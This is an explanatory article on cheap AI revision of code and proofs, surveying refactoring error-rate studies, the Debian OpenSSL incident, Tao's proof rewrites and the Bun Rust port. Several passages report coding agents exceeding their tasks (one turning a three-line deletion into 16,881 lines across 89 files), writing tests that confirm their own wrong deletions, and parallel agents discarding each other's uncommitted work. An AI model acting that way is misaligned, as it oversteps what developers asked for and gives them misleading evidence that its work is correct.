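# Cheap large-scale AI revision of code, proofs and technical documents: the errors it introduces and how they are checked

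## What changes when revising technical work costs almost nothing?

Programmers correct and extend programs for decades, mathematicians repair and shorten proofs, and engineers update the documents that explain why a machine is safe to use. A revision is any change to existing technical work, from one line to the whole. Large revisions used to take so much labour, and broke working parts so often, that people put them off or made small ones instead.

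AI systems have now removed most of the labour. Coding agents read and edit files, run commands, and repeat these steps until they judge the task done. They have ported all of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, which means they rewrote it in another programming language with the aim of keeping its behaviour the same. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math used dozens of agents to turn the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages, into a form that a computer can check. It is much less clear how much AI has reduced the second obstacle, the new errors that revision introduces.

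### Terms, and a small example

Programmers keep their work in a version-control system, which stores every past state of the files. A commit is one recorded change, with its author, time and message. A pull request is a proposed set of commits that other people review before it joins the main version. Most serious programs also have a test suite, a collection of automatic tests that each compare an actual result with an expected one. A regression is something that was right before a revision and is wrong after it.

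Refactoring is a kind of revision that should never cause regressions. The programmer Martin Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, defined it as a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and modify "without changing its observable behavior". The term also applies to proofs, where refactoring changes the structure of a proof but not the theorem it proves.

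The Python function below decides how many search results to show. It returns ten unless the caller asks for another number.

```python
# original
def page_size(limit=None):
    if limit is None:
        limit = 10
    return limit

# a refactoring: same answer for every input
def page_size(limit=None):
    return 10 if limit is None else limit

# looks like a refactoring, but is not one
def page_size(limit=None):
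    return limit or 10
```

The third version introduces a bug. Python's `or` skips any value that counts as false, including zero, so a caller who asks for zero results now gets ten instead of none. This version is also the shortest, and many programmers would call it the neatest.

Suppose the test suite checks only that no limit gives 10 and that a limit of 25 gives 25. All three versions pass both tests. The last version therefore contains a silent error, which is an error that a revision introduces and none of the checks in use detects. A third test with a limit of zero would expose it, but someone would have to think of testing that case.

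### Why people avoided large revisions

Working programmers use the word "refactoring" more loosely than Fowler does. *A Field Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits* (Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan, 2012) surveyed 1,290 Microsoft engineers who had used the word to describe their own changes, and 328 answered. When asked to define it, 46% of respondents did not mention preserving behaviour. One said that behaviour strictly should not change, but that people usually refactor while adding features or fixing bugs.

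About 28% of the same engineers said they held back from refactoring because of difficulties in the work itself, such as huge codebases, interdependent parts, coordination with other teams, and checking that the program is still correct afterwards. Many said they often don't start because their tests are too poor to catch mistakes. Others complained that refactoring touches more files, which burdens reviewers and makes conflicts with colleagues' changes more likely.

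JetBrains' *How Four Teams Stopped Postponing the Refactoring They Knew They Needed* (2026) cites a 2014 study of 328 Microsoft engineers, 76% of whom thought refactoring was likely to introduce subtle bugs or regressions. This figure reflects perceptions rather than counted bugs, but perceptions decide whether anyone starts refactoring.

Large refactorings often went undone. *Industry Experiences with Large-Scale Refactoring* (2022) surveyed 107 developers, 85% of whom reported at least ten years' experience. Their organisations carried out large refactorings, several over a system's lifetime, but also commonly gave them up because of the expected cost and because new features took priority. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, puts the share who had wanted to do a large refactoring but could not at 71%.

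Some of that caution probably did more harm than good. Kim and colleagues also examined Windows 7, where a dedicated team had spent years refactoring the system. Post-release defects fell by 12.2% more, on average, in the quarter of modules that the team refactored most than in other modified modules. The team was specialised and had its own tools, so this is evidence about careful refactoring by experts. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper had conflicting results, with one finding fewer defects after periods of heavy refactoring and another finding more bug reports. Still, a large revision can remove errors as well as add them, and when an organisation abandoned one, the old faults stayed in place.

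### Tao on rewriting a proof

Mathematicians had the same habit. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, described it in January 2026 in posts about a problem that AI had just solved, number 728 on a website where volunteers collect the hundreds of open questions Paul Erdős left. The problem is to determine how large the gap *a*+*b*−*n* can be when *a*, *b* and *n* are whole numbers and *a*!·*b*! divides *n*!·(*a*+*b*−*n*)!. The new theorem is that, for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any fixed ε between 0 and ½, there are infinitely many cases where the gap is between C₁ log *n* and C₂ log *n* and both *a* and *b* are between ε*n* and (1−ε)*n*.

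*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) records the solution's successive versions almost day by day. On 4 January Kevin Barreto announced a proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had translated it into the formal language of Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. However, Erdős's statement of the problem was vague, and the website's participants decided that this proof settled only part of what he had meant. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro for a stronger argument, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of the full result.

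That same day, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on its own proof to simplify it and got a new proof. Sothanaphan then worked with ChatGPT to extract a version people could read. ChatGPT wrote much of the text. Sothanaphan rewrote parts of it and checked everything by hand, to about the standard he would want before submitting his own paper to a journal. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao found one of the early texts "still somewhat clunky" and a later one close to acceptable for a research paper.

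Tao said this rewriting interested him more than the solution. Producing even one readable manuscript takes an author a long time, he wrote, so later revisions are mostly local, such as changing the proof of a single lemma after a referee's report. Authors avoid reworking the whole paper because it is laborious and quite likely to introduce new errors. He thought that AI could do much of the labour and that proof assistants could be used to guard against the errors. One argument could then exist in many versions, each as detailed as a particular reader wants, and people other than the original author could write them.

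He would still prefer a single official paper, held to the highest standard, with its essential portions written mostly by people. He could see a case for leaving routine proofs to AI text and Lean code. Looser AI-written versions could sit alongside the official paper.

In March 2026 Tao qualified his earlier posts. Discussion in the days after them had shown that the AI proof's methods were very close to those of a paper by Carl Pomerance, which Tao dates to 2014 and Sothanaphan to 2015. A participant with a good record of finding earlier solutions had searched the literature and found none. The connection became clear when others on the forum asked Pomerance. He replied on 11 January that a modification of his old argument should give a similar result, and then wrote a note showing that it did. The AI's proof was still the first to address the problem explicitly. Lean checks only whether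 each step follows, so it could not show whether the idea was new or whose it was.

A checked proof can also differ from the text meant to explain it. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT's draft relied on a map that was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs but didn't. The researchers noticed the error only after Aristotle had finished a formal proof, which puzzled them. When they translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty map with one that worked, so the result was sound even though the draft's argument for it was wrong.

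Formal checking has also become much faster since then. In June 2026, according to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), Tao reported that AI was finishing almost all the formalisation tasks in one of his number theory projects within hours. Weeks earlier, volunteers who knew both the mathematics and Lean had needed weeks to claim and finish such tasks. But in a later post, Tao described a growing mismatch between generating proofs, verifying them and digesting them, by which he means people coming to understand them. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports his view that the bottleneck has moved to verification, and suggests that the same could hold for coding.

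### The Debian OpenSSL clean-up, 2006 to 2008

The fear of new errors had good grounds long before AI. Its best-known vindication is a tidy-up of two lines.

OpenSSL is a widely used cryptography library, and Debian is a version of the Linux operating system whose volunteers package such libraries for users. Cryptographic keys are secure only if the random numbers used to make them are hard to predict. OpenSSL generated its random numbers from a pool into which programs mixed unpredictable data. Some of its code also mixed in the contents of unused memory. This was harmless, but it triggered so many warnings in Valgrind, a tool for finding memory faults, that programmers could miss warnings about real faults.

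A Debian maintainer traced the warnings to two identical lines, `MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`, in one file. One was in the function that hands out random bytes. It wasn't needed, and OpenSSL's developers had already provided a way to switch it off. The other actually added the unpredictable data to the pool, in the function written for that purpose.

*Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (Cox, 2008) reproduces the maintainer's exchange on an OpenSSL mailing list. On 1 May 2006 he proposed commenting out both lines, but said he had no idea what effect this would really have on the random number generator. Someone who appears to have been an OpenSSL developer replied that he was in favour if it helped with debugging. A reader later pointed out to Cox that the reply might have meant a temporary change for debugging only, which Cox had not considered.

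Debian's ticket for the clean-up, *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006), was closed as fixed on 14 May 2006. The project's security advisory, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), dates the first vulnerable package to 17 September 2006. The advisory came out on 13 May 2008, almost twenty months after that package.

For all that time the generator had essentially one varying input, the process ID, a number that the operating system gives each running program. According to the Debian Wiki, it could therefore produce only 32,767 streams of random numbers for each of three kinds of processor, or 98,301 in all. An attacker can generate every key of a given type and size and try them one by one. Weimer advised users to recreate all the key material that the faulty versions had produced. DSA keys counted as compromised if anyone had ever used them for signing or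 authentication on an affected machine, even if they had been generated elsewhere. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) cites a 2013 scan that still found the weak keys on 31,111 SSH servers, the machines that accept secure remote logins, or 0.34% of those using RSA keys.

When a reader suggested that a test could have caught the flaw, Cox replied that he could not think of a plausible one. Any single run of the generator still produced output that looked perfectly random, but two different machines had a good chance of producing the same output, and nobody tests for that. A chat log that another reader posted under the essay suggests that Luciano Bello discovered the flaw by accident, when he needed a lot of prime numbers and kept getting duplicates.

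Cox thought that a proper review, with an OpenSSL developer looking at the file before and after the change, would probably have caught the error. Tim Hudson's experience, described in *The actual change* (2008), is a reason to doubt this a little. Hudson, who used to handle vulnerability responses for another family of security software, read the patch after the announcement, knowing that it contained a disaster, and still missed the context on his first reading. The two lines look the same, and a diff does not show that they do different jobs, so he had to open the whole file.

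A member of the OpenSSL team offered a stricter rule in *The perils of security tools*: "never fix a bug you don't understand". This is a good rule for a two-line change, but applying it to a rewrite of an entire program requires someone to understand every edit, which is most of the work that AI rewriting was supposed to save.

### A simple cost model

The old caution and the new temptation both fit in one inequality. A revision is worth making if

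B > W + C + L

where B is its benefit, W the cost of writing it, C the cost of checking it (including repairs to whatever the checks find), and L the expected loss from the errors that get through. Any old errors that the revision removes count towards B.

Suppose a rewrite would bring a benefit worth 100 days of work. Writing it takes 200 days, checking it takes 20, and the expected loss is equivalent to 30. The total is 250 days, so nobody does it. If AI cuts the writing to one day, the total drops to 51 and the rewrite is worth doing, although it is no safer than before. Checking and expected loss now make up almost all of the total, and less checking means more loss.

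The loss depends on how many errors slip through:

expected silent errors = N × p × (1 − d)

N is the number of separate edits in a rewrite, p is the chance that a given edit is wrong, and d is the share of wrong edits that the checks catch. With N = 10,000, p = 0.001 and d = 0.9, a rewrite contains ten wrong edits on average, of which the checks catch nine and miss one. Ten such rewrites would leave an average of ten wrong edits in total.

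The invented figures above fit this case if each silent error sets the team back 30 days. If the team halves its checking from 20 days to 10, and d falls to 0.7 as a result, three errors get through instead of one. The expected loss rises to 90 days and the total to 101, so a rewrite that was clearly worthwhile now takes more time than it saves.

When writing took more effort, the number of edits, N, stayed small. An author who changes one lemma makes only a few edits, and even a few careless edits seldom include a silent error. When writing takes almost no effort, N grows because each revision is larger and people revise more often. A team that rewrites ten times as often as before must cut p × (1 − d), the rate of silent errors per edit, to a tenth to keep introducing silent errors at its old rate. With p unchanged, d would have to rise from 0.9 to 0.99.

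The formula assumes that errors are independent and that p is the same for every edit, and neither is quite true. If errors are independent, a rewrite with an expected count of one silent error has about a 63% chance of containing at least one. But a coding agent that misreads a convention may repeat the mistake in a hundred places. The average can still be one error per rewrite when 99 rewrites in 100 contain none and the other contains a hundred. A team would then learn very little about the next rewrite from seeing twenty clean ones in a row.

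The value of p is not constant either, and is presumably low for renaming a variable and high for changing a line whose purpose isn't clear from the surrounding code. In the Debian change, N was 2 and one of the two edits was wrong. The share of errors caught also varies, because a test suite that misses one kind of error will miss it again on every later run, and if the same AI writes both the new code and its tests, one misunderstanding can cause errors in both. The count of ten errors after ten rewrites also leaves out the chance that a later rewrite removes an earlier mistake.

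The loss per error is even harder to estimate. Most silent errors are minor, like the search page that shows ten results when someone asked for none, but a few are as serious as the Debian keys. The average loss from a few dozen ordinary mistakes would not account for those rare cases.

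## How often does AI refactoring change what code does?

Refactoring errors are easier to count than most because the new code should behave the same way as the old code, so researchers can run both and compare the results. From this they can estimate the chance that an edit is wrong and the share of wrong edits that the checks catch, which are two quantities in the formula for silent errors.

### A measurement on older models

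In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) gave six language models 364 short Python programs from three collections of programming exercises. They asked each model to make every program faster and, in a separate task, to make it simpler. They told the models to return a program unchanged if they could not improve it safely.

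A fuzzer, a tool that automatically generates many test inputs, ran the old and new versions on 2,000 inputs for a single function and 1,000 for a longer program. If the outputs differed even once, the refactoring counted as not equivalent. The tests used only inputs that the original program was meant to handle, because a search function for sorted lists, for example, may return anything for an unsorted one. GPT-4 had generated these input limits in earlier research, and people had checked them by hand.

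Both functions below remove duplicates from a list.

```python
# original: keeps the order in which items first appear
def unique(items):
    seen = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in seen:
            seen.append(item)
    return seen

# shorter, but it also sorts the items
def unique(items):
    return sorted(set(items))
```

Suppose the test suite covers the lists "a, b, b, c" and "d, d" and an empty list. The original and the new version both pass. A fuzzer will soon try an input like "c, a, c", for which the original returns "c, a" and the new version returns "a, c".

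Dristi and Dwyer discarded 830 of the 4,368 refactorings because they did not compile or ran out of time. About 26% of the remaining 3,538 (933) changed the code's output for at least one input. The rate was lowest for GPT-4o, at 19%, and highest for Codestral, at 35%. Refactorings meant to simplify code changed its output about as often as those meant to speed it up.

The exercises came with their own tests, and 202 of the 933 programs whose behaviour had changed still passed all of them, a little over 21%. If a team had 1,000 refactorings and 250 of them altered behaviour, tests with a 21% miss rate would catch about 197 of the 250 and miss about 53. The 750 sound refactorings would also pass, so the team would accept 803, of which about one in fifteen would be wrong.

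Having more tests made little difference. One collection has three tests per exercise on average and another has 21, yet the tests in each missed about 22% of the altered programs. The collection with more tests also has longer programs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tests.

Fuzzers miss errors too. If a refactoring changes the answer for one valid input in 10,000, then 1,000 random inputs have about a 90% chance of missing it. Good fuzzers do better by steering towards inputs that make the program take a new path. Dristi and Dwyer (2026) later automated their method in *DIFUZZI* and tested it on 500 pairs of programs. It caught every altered program that differed from the original by one planted edit, but only 92% of those written independently. The tool compares only return values and printed output, so it would not detect that a refactored program had stopped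 saving a file.

All six models in the first experiment are old (CodeLlama dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024), and they answered once, without running any code. The 19 to 35% range is therefore a poor guide to how coding agents perform at the end of 2026.

### Models of late 2026

*FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures. It tested six AI systems from the summer and early autumn of 2026 on 60 tasks, with three attempts at each. The systems had to make existing code faster without changing anything a caller could see. Hidden checks compared the results, errors, printed output and exit codes of the old and new versions, and any difference failed the run.

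Of the 1,080 runs, 306 (28%) failed these checks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash preserved behaviour in 80.0% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 79.4%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 78.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 70.0%, Claude Fable 5 in 64.4% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%.

Harder tasks may explain why this result looks no better than GPT-4o's. They involve up to 48,000 lines of code, and half of them are ports. Agents preserved behaviour in 86.5% of runs when they edited code in its original language, which implies a rate of roughly 57% for ports. Ports of whole packages did worst, at 32.6%. Editing in the original language is closest to ordinary refactoring, and 13.5% of those runs changed behaviour in some way. If tests missed 21% of those changes, as they did for the older models, about 28 in every 1,000 runs would produce an altered program that passed the tests. However, the 21% figure comes from much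 simpler programs.

Some failures were very narrow. In one task an agent rewrote Python code for handling network addresses, and the result passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks. The three it failed involved obscure rules about subnet masks, which mark the part of an address that identifies the network. An ordinary test suite could easily lack those three checks.

Of the 774 runs that passed the checks for preserved behaviour, 208 made the program slower, although the only goal was to make it faster. One image parser became thirty times slower.

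Agents also broke things when deleting unused code. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took code that developers had removed from 34 Python projects and put it back into the current versions, so that some tests failed. They then asked agents to find and delete it. The best of the seven models, GPT-6 Astra, fully repaired the code in only 23% of the 200 tasks.

Most unsuccessful runs left the job unfinished. In 115 of the 1,400 runs, or 8%, the agent also broke a test file that had been passing, and every model did this at least once. In 72 of those runs it also fixed at least one failing test file, so a developer who looked only at the original failures would have seen progress. The risk is probably higher than 8%, because on average more than half of each project's test files were failing at the start, and a new error in one of those would not count as a regression.

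Newer models seem to break code less often, though the improvement isn't steady. *TensorBench* (2026) measured how often agents' patches broke at least one existing test in a framework for numerical computing. The share of patches that did so fell from 27.1% for Claude 4.6 to 16.1% for Claude 4.7. Each version of OpenAI's Codex solved more of the tasks than the one before, but the share rose from 28.1% in version 5.3 to 36.7% in 5.4, then fell to 23.6% in 5.5.

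### Bigger jobs and deeper edits

Developers often refactor far more code at once than these exercises contain. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 large refactorings from open-source projects and had agents redo them from detailed descriptions. Each refactoring changed 92 files and about 2,600 lines on average. GPT-5.2 avoided a major regression in the project's tests in 76% of cases, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini in 47% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43%. All three models date from the second half of 2025.

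GPT-5.2 ran the tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, so more frequent testing does not explain the gap. GPT-5.2 made separate, targeted edits, whereas Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands indiscriminately. Such commands take little effort, but one that replaces `count` with `total` everywhere will also turn `discount` into `distotal`.

The agents were much worse at choosing a refactoring than at carrying one out. Thillen and colleagues scored each result on whether it passed the tests and how closely it matched the developers' own change. GPT-5.2 scored 69.6% when given a full description and 7.9% when given only a few words about the problem area. The lower score doesn't measure how often the model made errors, because there may be several good ways to refactor the same code.

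The type of edit also affects the risk. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent running a fairly small open model refactor 24,620 programming contest solutions twice each. The first time, the agent was told only to make the code easier to maintain. The second time, it could also use a tool that detects structural faults such as overlong functions. It never had access to the tests.

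With the general instruction, the agent mostly made small edits such as renaming variables. Its solutions passed all the tests 62% of the time in C++, 77% in Java and 82% in Python. With the tool, it split up long functions much more often, and the pass rates fell to 60%, 69% and 79%. Tool-related crashes could explain the whole drop in C++, but not the drops in Java and Python.

The mix of errors also changed. In C++, refactorings that failed to compile fell from 1,341 to 1,002, while those that ran but gave a wrong answer rose from 1,498 to 1,964. A compiler reports compilation failures immediately, but somebody has to write a test to find wrong answers.

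Even so, with the deeper edits, the share of runs that both passed every test and improved the tool's code-quality score rose by 21 to 26 percentage points. The agent's safer habit of renaming had a lower error rate partly because it improved so little. The deeper edits did worse only on very poorly structured code, which is what people most want to refactor. There, they broke behaviour so often that the general instruction produced more successful refactorings.

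### Repairing failed refactorings

*RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) presents a system that repairs failed AI refactorings, tested on ten open-source Java projects. Before repair, 68.4% of the refactorings passed their tests. Simple automatic fixes, such as restoring deleted imports and missing brackets, raised this to 80.3% without using a language model again.

For the remaining failures, a model received the error log and a comparison of the old and new code, explained the fault and wrote a correction. The system then reran the tests, for up to ten rounds. This raised the pass rate to 93.4%, and the best configuration reached 94.2%. Giving the model more of the surrounding project made the results slightly worse.

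These are large gains, but the repair loop stops when the tests pass, so it can only remove errors that the tests detect. In the example of 1,000 refactorings, a perfect loop would fix the 197 altered programs that failed a test and leave the other 53 unfixed. A repair could also add to the 53 if it made the failing test pass without restoring the old behaviour for other inputs.

Repairs can also break working code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 development requests, each building on the code left by the last. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed one repair. The average share of chains that ended with all tests passing rose from 51% to 59%, but the share in which a previously passing test failed at some point also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

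### Refactorings nobody asked for

The number of edits in a revision depends partly on whether the agent keeps to its task. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the task was to remove three lines of dead code, and the agent produced 16,881 lines of structural changes across 89 files. In another case, the task was to increase a timeout in an unreliable test, and the developers had to tell the agent to limit its changes to the "absolute minimum".

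Agents mix refactoring into other work less often than people do. Tian and colleagues examined 3,691 agent-written patches for 128 bug reports and feature requests in Java projects, none of them mainly about refactoring. The patches came from three agent frameworks running twelve models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Refactorings appeared in 21.43% of the agents' patches and in 36.72% of the human developers' patches for the same issues. Agents averaged 0.66 refactorings per patch, compared with 1.75 for people.

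Agents' patches with mixed-in refactorings were less likely to compile but, after controlling for other factors, not significantly less likely to solve the issue. The refactorings may not have caused the compile errors, because a difficult issue could lead to more of both. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a model reviewed the refactorings and removed or repaired those it flagged as unsafe or unnecessary. This raised the share of patches that compiled from 19.34% to 38.33% and solved another 2.79% of the previously unsolved cases.

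Agents also tend to keep editing finished code. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) asked five models to refactor each of 60 codebases ten times in a row. The agents made no edit in only 454 of the 3,000 turns. On the 50 codebases that implement algorithms, Claude Opus 4.8 first declined to edit after about three turns on average, while the GPT models usually kept editing until near the end of the ten turns. The agents were following a request, so this is a milder fault than changing 89 files without being asked.

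### Refactoring in working projects

Most refactoring by agents in practice is fairly modest. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) found 51,412 refactorings in 14,998 commits that agents had made to open-source Java projects. An earlier version of the study reported 15,451 refactorings, and other papers still cite that figure. Refactoring was the stated purpose of about a quarter of the commits, and the two most common operations in those commits were renaming a variable and changing its type. Classes became slightly smaller and simpler, but the number of known design faults did not consistently fall.

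*How do Agents Refactor* (Ottenhof, Penner and colleagues, 2026) found even more superficial work in its sample. The five most common operations by agents all involved annotations, which are labels attached to code for other tools to read. Claude Code averaged 763 refactorings per commit that contained any, compared with 15 for human developers. This average comes from only 22 commits, too few to support much of a conclusion about Claude Code in general. But if an agent adds hundreds of harmless labels, its error rate per refactoring could fall sharply.

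Neither study counted how often behaviour changed. *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* (Mockus, Banga and colleagues, 2026), the main evaluation of such a system in industry, didn't count this either. It drew on nine months of use at Meta. The system, RACER, looks for problems such as unused code and overly complex functions, writes changes, and runs builds and tests. A second agent assesses the quality of each change, and a human engineer must approve it before it is merged.

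RACER saved engineers significant effort, even after Mockus and colleagues counted the work of building and maintaining it. Files it had improved also needed less maintenance later, and the reduction was at least as large as for files that people had improved. This is good evidence that AI refactoring can be worth the effort. However, it covers only limited types of change, made with company-wide tests and human approval, so it does not show what would happen without those checks.

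### Agents and human developers

An error rate of 13.5% is hard to judge without knowing how often human developers make mistakes. *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from agents and people in Python projects on GitHub. It counted breaking changes, which alter a program's interface in ways that can stop other code from working with it, such as removing a function or adding a required parameter.

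The unit of analysis was the change that one commit makes to one file. Agents made potential breaking changes in 805 of 23,333 such file changes (3.45%), compared with 2,733 of 36,991 (7.40%) for people. The results varied a great deal by task.

| Task | Agents | Human developers |
|---|---:|---:|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
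| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents had lower rates for new features and bug fixes, but higher rates for refactoring and chores. They also did worse on performance improvements, which Ferdous and colleagues group with the building tasks. This result doesn't fit the paper's title very well, but it fits a simpler pattern in which agents do worse on jobs that should usually leave a program's interface unchanged.

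The comparison is limited because the detector matches 17 patterns in the code's syntax and cannot determine whether anyone was using the part that changed. Two of the researchers checked 94 of its findings by hand. One confirmed 90 and the other 88, so the detector finds real interface changes. But developers sometimes break an interface on purpose, such as when redesigning a feature, which may explain some of the high human rate for new features.

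The people and the agents were probably also doing different work. After filtering, the human pull requests contained about 36 of these file changes each, and the agents' contained about five. The agents' lower overall rate is therefore weak evidence that they are more careful. Their higher rate for refactoring is a little more informative because the type of task is nominally the same, although the refactorings could still differ in size and difficulty.

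### Why the rates cannot be ranked

It would be convenient to put all these percentages in order and see which models are safe, but they don't measure the same thing.

The rate can change several times over depending on the unit counted. Ferdous and colleagues found potential breaking changes in 3.45% of file changes, but 11.3% of agents' pull requests contained at least one. In the development chains that Cuadron and Gupta ran without feedback, a passing test broke at some point in 23% of chains for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for GPT-6 Astra and 43% for Kimi K3. If the breaks were independent and equally likely at each of the 20 requests in a chain, these figures would correspond to 1.3%, 2.1% and 2.8% per request.

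Detectors also differ in what they count as an error. A fuzzer would quickly find the error in the faulty `page_size` function, which returns ten results when someone asks for none. Ferdous and colleagues' detector would not flag it, because the function has the same name and parameters as the original. If a developer instead renamed the function everywhere, including in the project's tests, the tests would pass but the detector would report a breaking change.

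Researchers also start from different sets of refactorings. Dristi and Dwyer excluded code that did not compile, whereas Cordeiro and colleagues counted it as a failure. Hagatulah and colleagues hid the tests from the agent, while Thillen and colleagues let agents run them. Most of the studies have no human baseline for the same tasks. The 13.5% from FrontierRefactor therefore does not establish that agents are worse than developers at such work, or that they have improved since GPT-4o.

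Comparisons within one study, such as the one between two versions of a model on the same tasks, are safer than comparisons across studies. To know its own error rate, a team would have to measure it on its own code.

### Types of error

Cordeiro and colleagues sorted a sample of failed refactorings into eight types. The first eight rows below give each type's share, and the other three rows come from the studies of deletion, interfaces and speed. The examples are invented.

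| Type of error | Small example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---:|
| Misunderstood or invented context | The new code calls `order.total()`, but orders only have `get_total()` | 24.3% |
| Wrong or inconsistent renaming | `count` becomes `total`, except on one line | 15.3% |
| Added functions or variables | The new code silently removes spaces from a password | 13.7% |
| Incomplete code | The section that handles refunds is missing | 11.3% |
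| Syntax or structural error | A closing bracket is missing | 9.7% |
| Unhandled edge case | An average now fails for an empty list | 9.0% |
| Wrong type | The number 5 becomes the text "5", so 5 + 5 gives "55" | 8.7% |
| Variable out of scope | A new helper function uses a variable that exists only in the old function | 8.0% |
| Wrong deletion | An "unused" function turns out to run once a month | not counted |
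| Broken interface | A function loses a parameter that other programs still supply | not counted |
| Lost speed | The new code reads the same file again for every customer | not counted |

Tests had caught every error in that sample. The errors that tests miss probably include hardly any missing brackets and more mishandled edge cases, added behaviour and slowdowns.

Some errors depend on the order of code rather than its content. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a refactoring that moved part of a program into a new function but placed the function below a class that needed it. Python reads a file from top to bottom, so the program crashed when loaded. The model gpt-oss-20b reviewed the change and classified it as safe. GPT-5.2 found the error, but it also reported changes in behaviour in 196 of the other 216 refactorings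 it reviewed. A human expert disagreed with 133 of its reports.

The tests an agent writes can contain the same mistake as its code. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version of the program still needed, then wrote a test to confirm that the method was gone. That test passed, but one of the project's existing tests failed because it called the missing method.

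## What goes wrong when an entire program is rewritten at once?

In FrontierRefactor, where the programs had at most 48,000 lines, agents did worst at porting whole packages. In May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude ported a program more than ten times that size. The new version passed every test in the old version's suite, but at least 19 things that used to work no longer did.

Claude translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside web browsers, installs packages, runs tests and bundles source files. People download it more than 22 million times a month.

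Most public information about the port comes from Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and directed the port. He has worked at Anthropic since it bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. His account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), therefore also promotes his employer's product. But it is unusually detailed and admits mistakes, and outsiders can check much of it against Bun's public code.

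### Why Sumner wanted a port

Zig programmers have to specify when to release each piece of memory, while JavaScript releases memory automatically. Bun had to combine the two systems, and its developers kept finding places where it used memory after releasing it, released it twice, or never released it. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, and Rust code normally releases memory automatically when the variable that owns it goes out of scope.

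Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to port the program by hand, and that they could not fix bugs or add features in the meantime. He would never have done that, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time.

He decided to port everything at once and to translate mechanically, keeping each Rust file close to its Zig original and leaving any tidying for later. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run against both versions.

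### Eleven days in May

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---:|
| Zig code, without comments | 535,496 lines |
| Zig files | 1,448 |
| Lines added by the merged change | 1,009,272 |
| Time from start to merge | 11 days |
| Commits | 6,778 |
| Cost at Anthropic's public prices | about $165,000 |
| Test assertions on Linux | 1,386,826 |

An assertion compares one actual result with an expected one. The cost is about 31 cents per line of Zig.

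Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide. In a second document, it recorded how long the memory behind every field of every data structure had to stay valid, which Rust, unlike Zig, often requires programmers to specify. Other instances of Claude looked for mistakes in both documents, and Sumner read them too.

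According to Anthropic's guide to large code migrations (2026), the next step was a trial on three files. One agent translated them by following the rules, another translated them as an experienced Rust engineer would, and a third turned the differences into new rules. The trial exposed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through all 1,448 files.

Then Claude translated everything, with about 64 instances working at once and writing some 1,300 lines a minute at the peak. For each piece of code, one instance wrote it, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another made the corrections. None of the new code worked at this stage.

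Zig had compiled Bun as a single unit, but Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 units, called crates, so it would compile faster. Crates cannot depend on each other in a circle, and many parts of Bun did. Fixing this revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents used as a to-do list. Once the program compiled, it crashed on startup. The agents got its commands working one by one and then moved on to the test suite.

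At first, 972 test files failed on the project's test servers, and two days later 23 still did. All tests passed on Linux after another day and a half, and Windows came last. On 14 May every test passed on six combinations of operating system and processor, with none skipped or deleted. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and merged the change. Earlier that month he had written on Hacker News, as later quoted by the user legerdemain, that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely".

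A few tests failed because the Rust version worked better than the original. One of them gave Bun a settings file nested 25,000 levels deep and checked that it returned an error. The Rust version used less memory per level, so it read the file successfully.

### Mistakes caught before the merge

About two minutes into the full translation, instances of Claude that shared a directory began interfering with each other's work. One ran a Git command that sets all uncommitted changes aside, another brought changes back, and another discarded everything. Sumner told them to use no Git command except one that committed a specific file.

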